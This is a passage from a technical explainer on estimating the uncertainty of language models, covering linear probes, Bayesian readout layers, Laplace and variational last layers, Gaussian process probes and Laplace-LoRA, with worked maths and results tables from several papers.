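| Llama-2-chat-7B | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Llama-2-chat-13B | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
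| Phi-3-mini | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

On clear errors, the probe beat both softmax and the confidence the models stated in words. On subtle errors, it was close to chance and no better than perplexity overall. On natural responses, it did best for three of the four models, but by a large margin only for Phi-3-mini. Heo and colleagues attribute sequence probability's good results on natural responses to the length of wrong responses.

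The comparison on clear errors puts softmax at a disadvantage. Because GPT-4 wrote the responses, perplexity measures how likely the tested model would have been to write GPT-4's text, which has little to do with whether that text follows the instruction. The probe was trained on labelled examples of responses that did and did not follow instructions. The results show that hidden states contain information about broken instructions, but they are much weaker evidence of how a probe would compare with softmax on a model's own answers.

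### What a probe costs

Running a linear probe takes almost no computation. With a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, it needs 4,096 multiplications per answer, while the model needs billions for every token. Fitting the probe also takes little computation. Kossen and colleagues needed two large GPUs to get the hidden states of a 70-billion-parameter model, but an ordinary CPU was enough for the regression. Saving one 4,096-number state for each of 10,000 answers takes about 80 megabytes at two bytes per number, and saving the states from all 32 layers takes 2.6 gigabytes.

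Labeling takes more work, especially for P(IK), which needs many graded answers per question. At 32 answers each, 8,192 questions require 262,144 graded answers. Srey and colleagues found that 128 to 256 labels are often enough for a linear probe. Semantic entropy probes need no graded answers, but taking ten samples for each of 2,000 training questions still means generating 20,000 answers and comparing their meanings.

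A probe needs access to activations and fits only the model that produced its training data. Hidden states can differ in size, from 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7B to 8,192 in Llama-2-70B, and even models with hidden states of the same size use the dimensions differently. A new model also gets different questions wrong, so refitting the probe requires collecting and marking new answers. Resetting a softmax threshold for the new model would take about twenty labelled answers.

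## How does a Bayesian readout layer work?

Like an ordinary probe, a Bayesian readout layer sits on top of a frozen model. When a probe has 4,096 weights and 2,000 labelled answers to train on, very different sets of weights can fit the labels equally well but give different scores to a new answer. An ordinary probe keeps a single best-fitting set, while a Bayesian readout keeps a distribution over the possible sets of weights and averages their predictions.

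### Linear regression with a distribution over the weight

The method is easiest to follow in linear regression, where the calculation is exact. Suppose $y = wx$ plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Before seeing any data, we give the weight $w$ a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$, called the prior. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed data:

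$$p(w \mid \text{data}) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{w^2}{2\tau^2}\right)\prod_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{(y_i-wx_i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The exponents add up to a quadratic in $w$, so the result, the posterior, is also Gaussian. The terms in $w^2$ give its variance $s_w^2$, and the terms in $w$ then give its mean $\bar w$:

$$\frac{1}{s_w^2} = \frac{1}{\tau^2}+\frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \bar w = s_w^2\,\frac{\sum_i x_iy_i}{\sigma^2}$$

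If the data are two points, $y=1$ at $x=1$ and $y=2$ at $x=2$, with $\tau^2=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$, then $1/s_w^2 = 1 + 5/0.25 = 21$. The weight therefore has a variance of 1/21 = 0.048 and a mean of 20/21 = 0.952. The mean is slightly below 1 because the prior pulls it towards zero.

A prediction for a new $x$ can be off because of the noise or because of the weight, and the two variances add:

$$\text{predictive variance} = \sigma^2 + x^2 s_w^2$$

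| $x$ | Predicted $y$ | Variance from the weight | Predictive variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 9.52 | 4.76 | 5.01 |

Near the data, most of the variance is noise. At $x=10$, almost all of it comes from uncertainty about the weight, because a small error in the slope has a larger effect on the prediction further out.

The formula for $s_w^2$ contains the inputs but not the outputs. If the second data point had been $y=-5$ instead of $y=2$, the variance of the weight would still be 0.048, even though no straight line through zero would fit both points well. With a fixed $\sigma^2$, the weight's variance therefore measures how unfamiliar an input is but not how well the labels agree.

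For a hidden state $\mathbf v$ with 4,096 dimensions, the variance $s_w^2$ becomes a covariance matrix $\mathbf S$, and the variance from the weights becomes $\mathbf v^\top \mathbf S\,\mathbf v$. The 2,000 training answers can narrow the posterior in at most 2,000 directions, so the posterior is still as wide as the prior in at least 2,096. A new hidden state that points partly along those directions gets a high variance even if none of its numbers is unusual.

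### The Laplace approximation

A probe predicts whether an answer is right or wrong, so its likelihood contains a logistic function instead of a squared error. Multiplying this likelihood by a Gaussian prior gives a posterior that isn't Gaussian and has no simple formula. The Laplace approximation replaces this posterior with a Gaussian centred on the most probable weights.

An ordinary regularised probe already has those weights, because adding a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\mathbf w\rVert^2$ to the average NLL over $n$ answers is equivalent to using a Gaussian prior with variance $\tau^2 = 1/(n\lambda)$. Someone who has trained such a probe can therefore add the Laplace approximation without retraining.

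The spread comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their best values. For logistic regression, with $p_i$ the probe's output for training answer $i$, it is

$$\mathbf H = \frac{1}{\tau^2}\mathbf I+\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\mathbf v_i\mathbf v_i^\top, \qquad \mathbf S = \mathbf H^{-1}$$

The constant $b$ can be treated as a weight on an input that is always 1. Where the loss rises steeply, other weights fit much worse, so the posterior is narrow. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.25 for an answer scored 0.5, which is on the decision boundary, and about 0.01 for one scored 0.99, so the first answer narrows the posterior about 25 times as much as the second.

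A forum survey, *Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)*, warns that quick Hessian approximations give bad results for neural networks, because the Hessian can be singular and the loss surface can be bumpy at small scales. A logistic readout with a Gaussian prior avoids both problems, since its loss has a single minimum and the prior guarantees some curvature in every direction. The Gaussian approximation can still have the wrong shape, because it is symmetric and the true posterior can be skewed. This happens when the readout can separate the training answers perfectly, as it often can with more dimensions than labels. Larger weights then keep improving the fit, and only the prior limits their size.

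The Hessian for a readout with 4,097 weights has about 17 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle. Llama's whole output layer has over 500 million weights, and its Hessian would have more than $10^{17}$ entries. *Laplace Redux* (2021) reviews versions that need less memory and computation and provides a software library for them.

One version that takes less computation keeps only the diagonal of the Hessian, which ignores how the weights depend on one another. For example, suppose the regression above has a second feature that equals the first in both training examples, with the same prior on its weight. The data then constrain the sum of the two weights but not their difference. The exact variance from the weights is 4.9 for a new input of (10, 10) and 200 for (10, −10), a combination unlike anything in the training data. The diagonal version gives 9.5 for both.

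### Averaging over the weights

For a new answer, the Gaussian over weights gives a Gaussian over the probe's logit, with mean $\bar z = \mathbf w\cdot\mathbf v + b$ and variance $s^2 = \mathbf v^\top\mathbf S\,\mathbf v$. The readout's confidence is the probability averaged over this Gaussian.

Suppose the logit has a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, so its standard deviation is 2. The ordinary probe would give a confidence of 0.95. Logits one standard deviation below and above the mean, 1 and 5, give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.99, which average 0.86. This average is below 0.95 because the probability at the mean is already close to 1, so raising the logit by 2 increases the probability less than lowering it by 2 decreases it.

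An approximation that David Spiegelhalter and Steffen Lauritzen used in 1990 gives the average directly:

$$P(\text{right}) \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-z'}}, \qquad z' = \frac{\bar z}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}$$

The approximation replaces the logistic function with the cumulative Gaussian, a similar S-shaped curve whose average over a Gaussian has an exact formula. In the example, the denominator is $\sqrt{1+4\pi/8} = 1.60$, so the logit shrinks from 3 to 1.87 and the confidence falls from 0.95 to about 0.87.

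The readout needs about 17 million multiplications per answer to compute the variance, far more than an ordinary probe needs but far fewer than the language model does. With more than two classes there is no equally simple formula, so researchers usually draw several sets of weights from the posterior and average the resulting softmax probabilities.

### When the ranking changes

If every answer had the same variance, the correction would divide every logit by the same number. This is temperature scaling with a temperature derived from the posterior, and it can't change AUROC or AURC. Fitting a temperature to held-out labels would have the same effect with less work.

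The correction changes the ranking of answers only if some are more unfamiliar than others with similar logits. For example, the ordinary probe gives the answer above a confidence of 0.95, and gives 0.92 to a second answer with a mean logit of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5. After the correction, the first answer's confidence is 0.87 and the second's is 0.91, so the second ranks higher.

The correction can change how answers are ranked only if the hidden state has at least two directions, so that an answer can be unfamiliar without having an extreme logit. With a single feature and no constant, the logit and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to the feature, so the corrected logit still rises whenever the original does, even though the variances differ.

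The correction also can't fix some errors in the ranking. It moves every probability towards 0.5 and never across it. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proves this for two-class networks. If the ordinary probe gives a wrong answer 0.6 and a right answer 0.4, no posterior variance can rank the right answer higher. The correction also raises low scores. An answer with a mean logit of −3 and a variance of 4 goes from 0.05 to 0.13, so an unfamiliar answer that looks wrong can move up the ranking. The higher score is the right estimate if the variance reflects real uncertainty, but a user who wants unfamiliar answers checked first would have to look at the variance separately.

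### Confidence far from the training data

Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that ReLU networks, a common type of neural network built from piecewise linear functions, become almost completely certain about nearly any input if you multiply it by a large enough number. Kristiadi and colleagues wanted to fix this overconfidence, and proved that for two classes, a Gaussian over only the last layer's weights keeps the confidence below a limit.

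In the running example, doubling the hidden state (and ignoring the constant $b$) doubles the logit to 6 and quadruples its variance to 16. The ordinary confidence rises to 0.998, while the corrected one is 0.90. However long the hidden state gets, the corrected confidence never exceeds 0.92. That is still high for an input unlike anything in the training set, so "Fixes" in the paper's title is too strong. The limit on confidence depends on the mean and covariance of the weights.

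They tested the method on image classifiers. The AUROCs below measure how well confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images, not right answers from wrong ones. The datasets are CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of object), SVHN (house numbers), LSUN (scenes), and MNIST (handwritten digits).

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary network | Temperature scaling | Last-layer Laplace |
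| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.958 | 0.961 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.919 | 0.922 | 0.927 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise × 2,000 | 0.109 | 0.100 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | Random noise × 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.068 | 0.096 |

On noise multiplied by 2,000, the Laplace approximation made a useless CIFAR-10 detector perfect, but on real photographs it added less than 0.01. On the MNIST network it failed even on noise, with an average confidence of 99.9%, although a Laplace approximation over all the layers reached 0.973. The proof doesn't cover these problems, which have ten classes. The comparison on noise also favours the Bayesian method, because the researchers chose the prior variance partly by how uncertain the network became on random noise images.

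The large gains are mostly irrelevant to language models, which usually rescale the final hidden state to a roughly fixed length before the output layer. A readout placed after that step never receives a vector 2,000 times too long. An unfamiliar question is more like the inputs in the SVHN and LSUN rows, where the differences were small.

### Variational last layers

Laplace finds the best weights first and works out their spread afterwards. Variational methods fit the mean and the spread together. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, designed a training objective that does this without drawing random weights. For classification with $n$ training examples, and leaving out an optional noise term, it maximises

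$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\bar z_{i,y_i}-\ln\sum_k e^{\bar z_{ik}+s_{ik}^2/2}\right]-\frac1n\,\text{KL}(q\,\Vert\,\text{prior})$$

Here $\bar z_{ik}$ and $s_{ik}^2$ are the mean and variance of the logit for class $k$, $y_i$ is the right class, and $q$ is the Gaussian over the weights. With zero variances, the bracket is the log probability of the right class, which ordinary training also maximises. In the question about the planet with the shortest day, the logits of 1, 3, 0 and 2 give Jupiter a log probability of −0.44. If each logit has a variance of 1, the bracket falls to −0.94, so fitting the labels pushes the variances down.

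The KL divergence, which measures how far $q$ is from the prior, has the opposite effect. It grows without limit as any variance approaches zero, so the fit can't collapse to a single set of weights. Because the objective divides it by $n$, it matters less as the training set grows.

The whole expression is a lower bound on the log probability of the training labels (per example) after averaging over the prior. For regression the bound can be exact, and maximising it then gives the posterior derived at the start of this section. For classification the bound is only approximate.

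Harrison and colleagues trained the layer either together with the rest of the network or afterwards, on frozen features. Only the second option gives a readout for a frozen language model. On image classification, no method did best throughout:

| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 NLL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 0.028 | 0.183 | 0.107 | 0.941 |
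| Laplace last layer, frozen features | 0.010 | 0.133 | 0.210 | 1.048 |
| Variational last layer, frozen features | 0.024 | 0.176 | 0.063 | 0.831 |
| Variational last layer, trained with the network | 0.022 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.913 |

The Laplace approximation was clearly best on CIFAR-10, but it did worse than the ordinary network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The variational layer on frozen features beat the ordinary network on both datasets, though only slightly on CIFAR-10. A second variational version, which models the distribution of features within each class, did badly on frozen features, with an NLL of 3.026 on CIFAR-100. The tables don't include temperature scaling, which fits only one number, so they don't show whether any of these layers does better than it.

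In one experiment, classifiers were trained to tell positive IMDB film reviews from negative ones using the last token's final hidden state from OPT-175B, an open language model from Meta. The training sets ranged from 10 to 25,000 reviews. With few reviews, the variational layers had clearly lower NLL and ECE than an ordinary small network on the same features. A Bayesian method should help most in this case, because the weights are least certain when there is little training data. But the labels concern the reviewer's opinion, not whether a model's answer is correct, and the comparison leaves out temperature scaling and OPT's own softmax probabilities.

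The variational layer is cheap to train. On CIFAR-10 it added 5.2% to the time per training step.

### Gaussian process probes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It uses a kernel instead of a distribution over weights. The kernel gives the covariance between the function's values at any two inputs. If the kernel is high for two hidden states, a label for one strongly affects the prediction for the other.

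Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, use a kernel close to the cosine of the angle between two hidden states $\mathbf a$ and $\mathbf a'$. Scaled so that every input has the same prior variance $v$, as their method requires, it is

$$k(\mathbf a,\mathbf a') = v\,\frac{\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf a'+1}{\sqrt{\lVert\mathbf a\rVert^2+1}\,\sqrt{\lVert\mathbf a'\rVert^2+1}}$$

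This is still a Bayesian linear readout, because the same covariances result from adding a constant 1 to each hidden state, rescaling the result to a fixed length and giving the weights a Gaussian prior. Because of the rescaling, how unfamiliar a hidden state looks depends almost entirely on its direction rather than its length.

The method describes the probability of a positive label at each point by a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. In the main tests, it starts as Beta(0.1, 0.1), which has a mean of 0.5 but puts most of its weight near 0 and 1. A positive example changes it to Beta(5.1, 0.1) at that point, with a mean of 0.98. A positive and a negative example at the same point give roughly Beta(5.1, 5.1), which also has a mean of 0.5 but is concentrated around it. An ordinary probe could output 0.5 both with no data and with contradictory data.

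Wang and colleagues therefore report three numbers. The judged probability is the mean of the distribution of probabilities, "alea" is the average entropy of the label, and "episteme" measures how concentrated the distribution is. In one example, they probed an image model for whether an olive is a fruit. The judged probability was 57%, with an episteme of 2.3, and about 60% of people say that an olive is a fruit. They also labelled an olive in a martini glass with an invented word, "blicket", and probed for whether an olive on a tree is also a blicket. The judged probability was 91%, but the episteme was only 0.49 because the probe had so little data.

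The Gaussian process probe and ordinary linear probes had about the same AUROC on images of coloured shapes, and some concepts needed only ten labelled examples. The Gaussian process probe did better when positive labels were randomly changed to negative. If half of the positive labels are changed, the right probability for a positive image is 0.5. The Gaussian process probe's estimates centred on 0.5, while an ensemble of 100 linear probes, each trained on a random resample of the examples, gave extreme probabilities once it had eight or more examples.

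This matters for correctness labels, because a model that guesses gets some answers right by luck. But the experiments all used image models. Also, with so few examples, an ensemble of probes with little or no regularisation would be expected to give extreme values, and a more strongly regularised probe might have done much better. In tests of detecting unfamiliar inputs, the new method matched the best of the other methods on each task, but the unfamiliar inputs were again random noise.

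### A Bayesian head for question answering

*Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering* (Di Sipio, 2025) applies a Bayesian readout to multiple-choice questions. One experiment uses a frozen language model and another uses CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday reasoning questions, but neither uses both.

The frozen model was DistilBERT, a small text encoder from 2019. Di Sipio wrote 30 easy questions with three options each, such as "Which animal barks?", encoded each question with each option, and joined the three resulting vectors of 768 numbers. A readout with about 7,000 weights then chose between the options. That was few enough weights for Di Sipio to sample from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo rather than approximate it with a Gaussian. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves through the space of weights and visits each region in proportion to its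 posterior probability.

Accuracy rose when the readout declined to answer the questions it was least confident about. But it tended to be overconfident, and in one example it was very confident and wrong. Thirty questions provide very little information about such a readout, because each three-option question can constrain at most two directions in weight space. The labels therefore leave more than 6,800 directions exactly as the prior set them. The answer key also wrongly gives Kyoto as the capital of Japan.

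For CommonsenseQA, Di Sipio used the larger encoder BERT-base and trained LoRA adapters in its last two layters together with a linear readout. The Laplace approximation covered only the readout, although the paper's introduction describes a posterior over the adapters too. Di Sipio used a diagonal estimate of the curvature and averaged predictions over about 30 draws of the readout weights. To save time, Di Sipio cut each question from five options to three, which raises the accuracy of random guessing from 20% to 33%.

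The paper plots its results but doesn't give numbers for accuracy or calibration error. When the system could decline questions, the Laplace version was slightly more accurate than the same network with one fixed value for each weight. Both were close to calibrated, with little difference between them. Di Sipio calls the effect "modest" and says the main benefit is having a posterior at all. He describes the aim as educational and concludes that lightweight Bayesian layers are a viable way for a system to say "I don't know".

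That conclusion is true, but it also holds without a Bayesian method. The network with a single value for each weight did almost as well when it too could decline its least confident answers. The diagonal approximation may partly explain the small difference, since it misses unfamiliar combinations of familiar features.

### What the posterior covers

A Bayesian readout measures uncertainty about its own weights. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) gives the general formula for last-layer Laplace, which fixes the weights of every earlier layer at their best-fitting values. When the readout is added to a frozen language model, those fixed weights include all of the language model's own. The variance can therefore be small even when the language model answers incorrectly, because it reflects only how well the labelled answers determine the readout's output for a given hidden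 state.

A Bayesian readout's uncertainty about its own weights can be low even where the language model lacks knowledge. Suppose hidden states in one region belong to right answers half of the time, and we have 10,000 labelled examples from that region. The readout will assign a new answer there a confidence of 0.5 with almost no variance, so the "epistemic" term in its entropy will be close to zero, even if the language model gets these answers wrong purely from lack of knowledge. Laplace-LoRA and similar methods put a distribution over small adapters inside the model, which covers more of the weights but still not most of them.

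The posterior also narrows as labels accumulate. Once the labels outweigh the prior, the variance of a logit falls roughly in proportion to their number. If an answer has a mean logit of 3 throughout, and a variance of 4 with 200 labels, the correction soon disappears:

| Labelled answers | Variance of the logit | Corrected confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 4 | 0.867 |
| 2,000 | 0.4 | 0.942 |
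| 20,000 | 0.04 | 0.952 |
| No correction | 0 | 0.953 |

The forum review makes the same point about neural networks in general, and criticizes some papers for inflating their epistemic uncertainty by confusing it with total uncertainty. Dakhmouche and colleagues used nearly 100,000 training questions for their Bayesian Linear Lens, which fits separate Bayesian regressions to the hidden states of right and wrong answers. With that much data, uncertainty about the fitted weights should be small for familiar questions, so any large gain would probably have to come from something else, such as the choice of features.

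With few labels, the prior strongly affects the prediction, and a tight prior can make it both wrong and confident. If $\tau^2$ is 0.01 instead of 1 in the regression example, the predicted value at $x=10$ is 1.67 with a standard deviation of 1.04. The line through the data points gives 10, which is eight standard deviations away.

A prior can also be too wide. Kristiadi and colleagues showed that raising the prior variance lowers confidence, even on familiar inputs. People often choose the variance that gives held-out labels the highest likelihood, but this only tests it near the training data. A variance that works for one network may also be extreme for another. Harrison and colleagues found a prior variance of 1 reasonable for their layers, but a standardised hidden state with 4,096 dimensions has an average squared length of 4,096, so this prior would give its logit a standard deviation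 of 64 before training. Nearly every set of weights drawn from the prior would then give nearly every answer a probability of being correct close to 0 or 1. Reducing the logit's standard deviation to 2 would require a prior variance of about 0.001.

The readout's variance depends on the question only through $\mathbf v$. If the frozen model maps an unfamiliar question to a hidden state typical of familiar ones, the variance will also be typical of familiar questions, and changing the prior won't separate them. For example, a question about an obscure moon might produce nearly the same hidden state as one about Jupiter and get the same low variance.

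## What do Bayesian adapters add to a fine-tuned model?

Bayesian adapters put a distribution over weights inside the model, whereas a Bayesian readout treats every weight below it as certain. With adapters, different draws of the weights can therefore give different hidden states for the same question. Researchers have mostly used them to correct the severe overconfidence that models tend to develop when fine-tuned on a few hundred or a few thousand multiple-choice questions. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* that large pretrained models are already fairly well calibrated, so a Bayesian method has less to correct before fine-tuning.

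### Why fine-tuning causes overconfidence

Fine-tuning minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the right option. Once the model gets all its training questions right, it can lower the NLL further just by scaling up its logits. For example, raising the right option's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the NLL on that question from 0.105 to 0.010.

On new questions, the extra confidence raises the NLL wherever the model is wrong. If the model gets 70% of new two-option questions right, its NLL is 0.61 with a confidence of 0.7 in every answer, 0.76 with 0.9, and 1.39 with 0.99.

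Small training sets make this worse because the model sees each question many times. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four questions per step. By step 5,000, it had seen each of the 640 questions in the small WinoGrande set about 31 times, but each of the 9,430 yes-or-no questions in BoolQ about twice. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.312 on WinoGrande and 0.040 on BoolQ.

The NLL on WinoGrande was 3.15, which is worse than the 0.69 that would come from giving both options a probability of 0.5. Only a third of the answers were wrong, so each wrong answer must have contributed about 9.7 on average. That corresponds to giving the right option a probability of about 1 in 16,000.

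Fine-tuning can worsen a model's calibration without much change in its accuracy. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Fine-Tuned LLMs Using LoRA Ensembles*, Balabanov and Linander (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA. The loss on held-out questions was lowest after about three passes through the training set. After that, the loss and the expected calibration error (ECE) both rose, while accuracy barely fell.

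### From seven billion weights to a few million

The full Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes the problem smaller by freezing each original weight matrix $\mathbf W_0$ and training a correction that is the product of two thin matrices. For an input $\mathbf a$, the output becomes

$$\mathbf h = \mathbf W_0\mathbf a + \mathbf B\mathbf A\mathbf a$$

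In Llama-2-7B's attention blocks, $\mathbf W_0$ is 4,096 × 4,096 and has 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 8, $\mathbf A$ is 8 × 4,096 and $\mathbf B$ is 4,096 × 8, so the adapter has 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. $\mathbf B$ usually starts at zero, so fine-tuning starts from the unchanged pretrained model.

Yang and colleagues put adapters on the query and value matrices in each attention block, adding 131,072 trainable weights per layer. They also adapted the output layer and report a total of roughly 6 million trainable weights, although the adapters they describe add up to about 4.5 million. Mistral-7B has a smaller value matrix, so adapters on the same two matrices have 106,496 trainable weights per layer and 3,407,872 over all 32 layers.

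### Laplace-LoRA step by step

Yang and colleagues' method, Laplace-LoRA, fine-tunes the model as usual, then centres the posterior on the resulting weights. The Laplace approximation assumes that these are the most probable weights, which is only roughly true here because training used no penalty on large weights and stopped after a fixed number of steps.

The second step estimates the curvature of the loss. Even for 6 million weights, the Hessian would have 36 trillion entries. Laplace-LoRA therefore treats each adapter matrix separately and approximates its curvature from two smaller matrices. If $\mathbf g$ is the gradient of the log probability with respect to the matrix's output, the approximation for $n$ training questions is

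$$\mathbf H \approx \frac{1}{\tau^2}\mathbf I + n\;\overline{\mathbf a\mathbf a^\top}\otimes\overline{\mathbf g\mathbf g^\top}$$

The bars denote averages over the training data, and the Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the entire second matrix. For $\mathbf A$, the exact curvature matrix would have over a billion entries, while the two factors are 4,096 × 4,096 and 8 × 8. The larger factor is still as big as the frozen weight matrix, so Yang and colleagues keep only its main directions. Storing ten directions takes 40,960 numbers.

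As in a Bayesian readout, questions the model answers with near certainty add almost no curvature. An overfitted model therefore gets a wide posterior, and the width depends heavily on the prior variance $\tau^2$.

The third step sets that variance. Laplace-LoRA chooses the value that maximises the evidence, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over all weights the prior allows. With $D$ weights, fitted values $\hat\theta$ and posterior covariance $\mathbf S$, the approximation is

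$$\ln P(\text{labels}) \approx \ln P(\text{labels}\mid\hat\theta)+\ln P(\hat\theta)+\frac D2\ln 2\pi+\frac12\ln|\mathbf S|$$

A very narrow prior makes the fitted weights improbable, while a very wide one spreads its probability over many weights that fit the data badly. The evidence (marginal likelihood) is highest for a width in between, and using it to choose the width requires no validation set.

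The fourth step linearises the model, treating each logit as a straight-line function of the adapter weights near their fitted values. The option logits for a new question then have a Gaussian distribution centred on the fine-tuned model's logits, with covariance $\mathbf J\mathbf S\mathbf J^\top$, where $\mathbf J$ contains the gradients of the option logits with respect to the adapter weights.

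Finally, Laplace-LoRA draws sets of logits from this Gaussian, applies the softmax to each and averages the probabilities. The draws take little computation because they don't require running the model again.

The covariances between the options' logits affect the average probability. Suppose two options have mean logits of 3 and 0, each with a variance of 4. If the logits always move together, their difference stays at 3 and the first option keeps its probability of 0.95. If they vary independently, the difference has a variance of 8, and the first option's average probability falls to about 0.81. Yang and colleagues found that approximations that ignored these covariances sometimes did worse.

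### Calibration on six tasks

The Laplace-LoRA experiments used two sizes of WinoGrande, the Challenge and Easy sets of ARC, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and BoolQ. The table shows the results after 5,000 training steps, with the prior chosen to maximize the model evidence (marginal likelihood). "Last layer" is a version that puts a distribution over only the output layer's adapter weights.

| Task | Training questions | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, all layers | ECE, fine-tuned | ECE, last layer | ECE, all layers | NLL, fine-tuned | NLL, last layer | NLL, all layers |
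| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WinoGrande, small | 640 | 67.4% | 67.3% | 0.312 | 0.228 | 0.021 | 3.15 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,120 | 66.3% | 65.3% | 0.310 | 0.182 | 0.074 | 3.28 | 1.21 | 0.88 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,250 | 84.7% | 85.1% | 0.134 | 0.116 | 0.054 | 1.26 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 2,560 | 73.4% | 73.4% | 0.230 | 0.226 | 0.074 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.63 |
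| OpenBookQA | 4,960 | 78.7% | 78.9% | 0.161 | 0.158 | 0.064 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| BoolQ | 9,430 | 86.1% | 86.1% | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.021 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

The all-layer version improved calibration a great deal on every task except BoolQ, where there was little to fix. Accuracy hardly changed.

The last-layer version is close to a Bayesian readout, although it chooses between options instead of predicting whether an answer is correct. It barely helped on the three largest training sets. In the all-layer version, almost all the variance in the logits came from adapters below the output layer, so a posterior over the output layer alone missed most of that variance. A posterior over only eight layers did nearly as well as one over all of them, with an average ECE of 0.053 compared with 0.051 and an average NLL of 0.62 compared with 0.60.

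The last-layer version did much better when its prior was tuned on labelled data. Yang and colleagues held out a fifth of the training questions and chose the prior variance that gave the lowest NLL on them. The last-layer version's average ECE was then 0.054, against 0.048 for the all-layer version. The chosen variance made the output weights far more uncertain than the evidence implied. A Bayesian last layer may therefore be nearly enough for calibration if its prior is tuned on labels, but the spread of its posterior no longer measures how uncertain the weights are.

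Laplace-LoRA was less reliable on Mistral-7B. It lowered the NLL on all six tasks, but the ECE rose from 0.161 to 0.218 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.085 to 0.216 on ARC-Easy. The correction probably went too far and made the model underconfident, which NLL penalizes less than confident errors. On Llama-2-7B, the diagonal approximation gave a worse ECE than ordinary fine-tuning on three of the six tasks.

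### Temperature scaling gets most of the gain

The next table shows each method's average over the six tasks. The first two columns of numbers are for models trained on all the training questions for 5,000 steps. The next two are for models trained with a fifth of the questions held out for validation, using the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, so they aren't directly comparable with the first two. The last column counts only what it takes to answer a new question.

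| Method on Llama-2-7B | ECE, no validation set | NLL, no validation set | ECE, with validation set | NLL, with validation set | Computation per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.198 | 1.76 | 0.180 | 1.42 | 1 pass |
| Dropout left on, 10 runs averaged | 0.188 | 1.58 | 0.173 | 1.31 | 10 passes |
| Up to 3 recent checkpoints averaged | 0.163 | 1.28 | 0.152 | 1.06 | Up to 3 passes |
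| 3 separately trained adapters | 0.152 | 1.33 | – | – | 3 passes |
| Temperature scaling | – | – | 0.064 | 0.60 | 1 pass |
| Laplace, last layer | 0.158 | 0.97 | 0.054 | 0.61 | 1 pass and a small calculation |
| Laplace, all layers | 0.051 | 0.60 | 0.048 | 0.57 | 1 pass and a gradient for each option |

Dropout, which randomly switches off some activations, helped very little. Averaging checkpoints or adapters helped more but left most of the overconfidence in place.

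Temperature scaling, which fits one number, reduced NLL about 97% as much as the all-layer Laplace version did. Yang and colleagues themselves call it "very competitive". On RoBERTa-base, an older and much smaller text encoder, the two methods had the same average NLL of 0.51 across six classification tasks. These similar results make sense if the Laplace correction depends heavily on the prior variance, which is also one number chosen for the whole model.

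Unlike temperature scaling, Laplace-LoRA doesn't need validation labels if its prior is set using the model evidence. Used this way, it reached an NLL of 0.60. This is an advantage when labels are scarce, although holding out a fifth of the questions only lowered average accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning from 76.1% to 75.7%.

The comparison with early stopping is incomplete because Yang and colleagues' tables don't include stopping at the lowest validation NLL. That would be a better baseline than choosing the checkpoint with the highest accuracy, which is a poor way to prevent overconfidence because accuracy can hold steady as confidence grows. On the medium WinoGrande set, the highest-accuracy checkpoint had an NLL of 2.43, worse than the 1.51 at step 5,000 in the other setup. Balabanov and Linander's loss curves suggest that stopping at the lowest validation NLL would help.

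Some of the improved scores are also worse than giving every answer the same confidence. On the small WinoGrande set with held-out labels, accuracy was about 67%, and a constant confidence of 0.67 would have an NLL of about 0.63. Temperature scaling and all-layer Laplace removed much of the harm from overconfidence, but their NLLs were still worse, at 0.68 and 0.66.

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Balabanov and Linander report AUROC or AURC. This is a serious gap, because a posterior's main advantage over temperature scaling is that it can lower confidence on unfamiliar questions relative to others, and calibration scores don't show whether those are the questions the model is more likely to get wrong.

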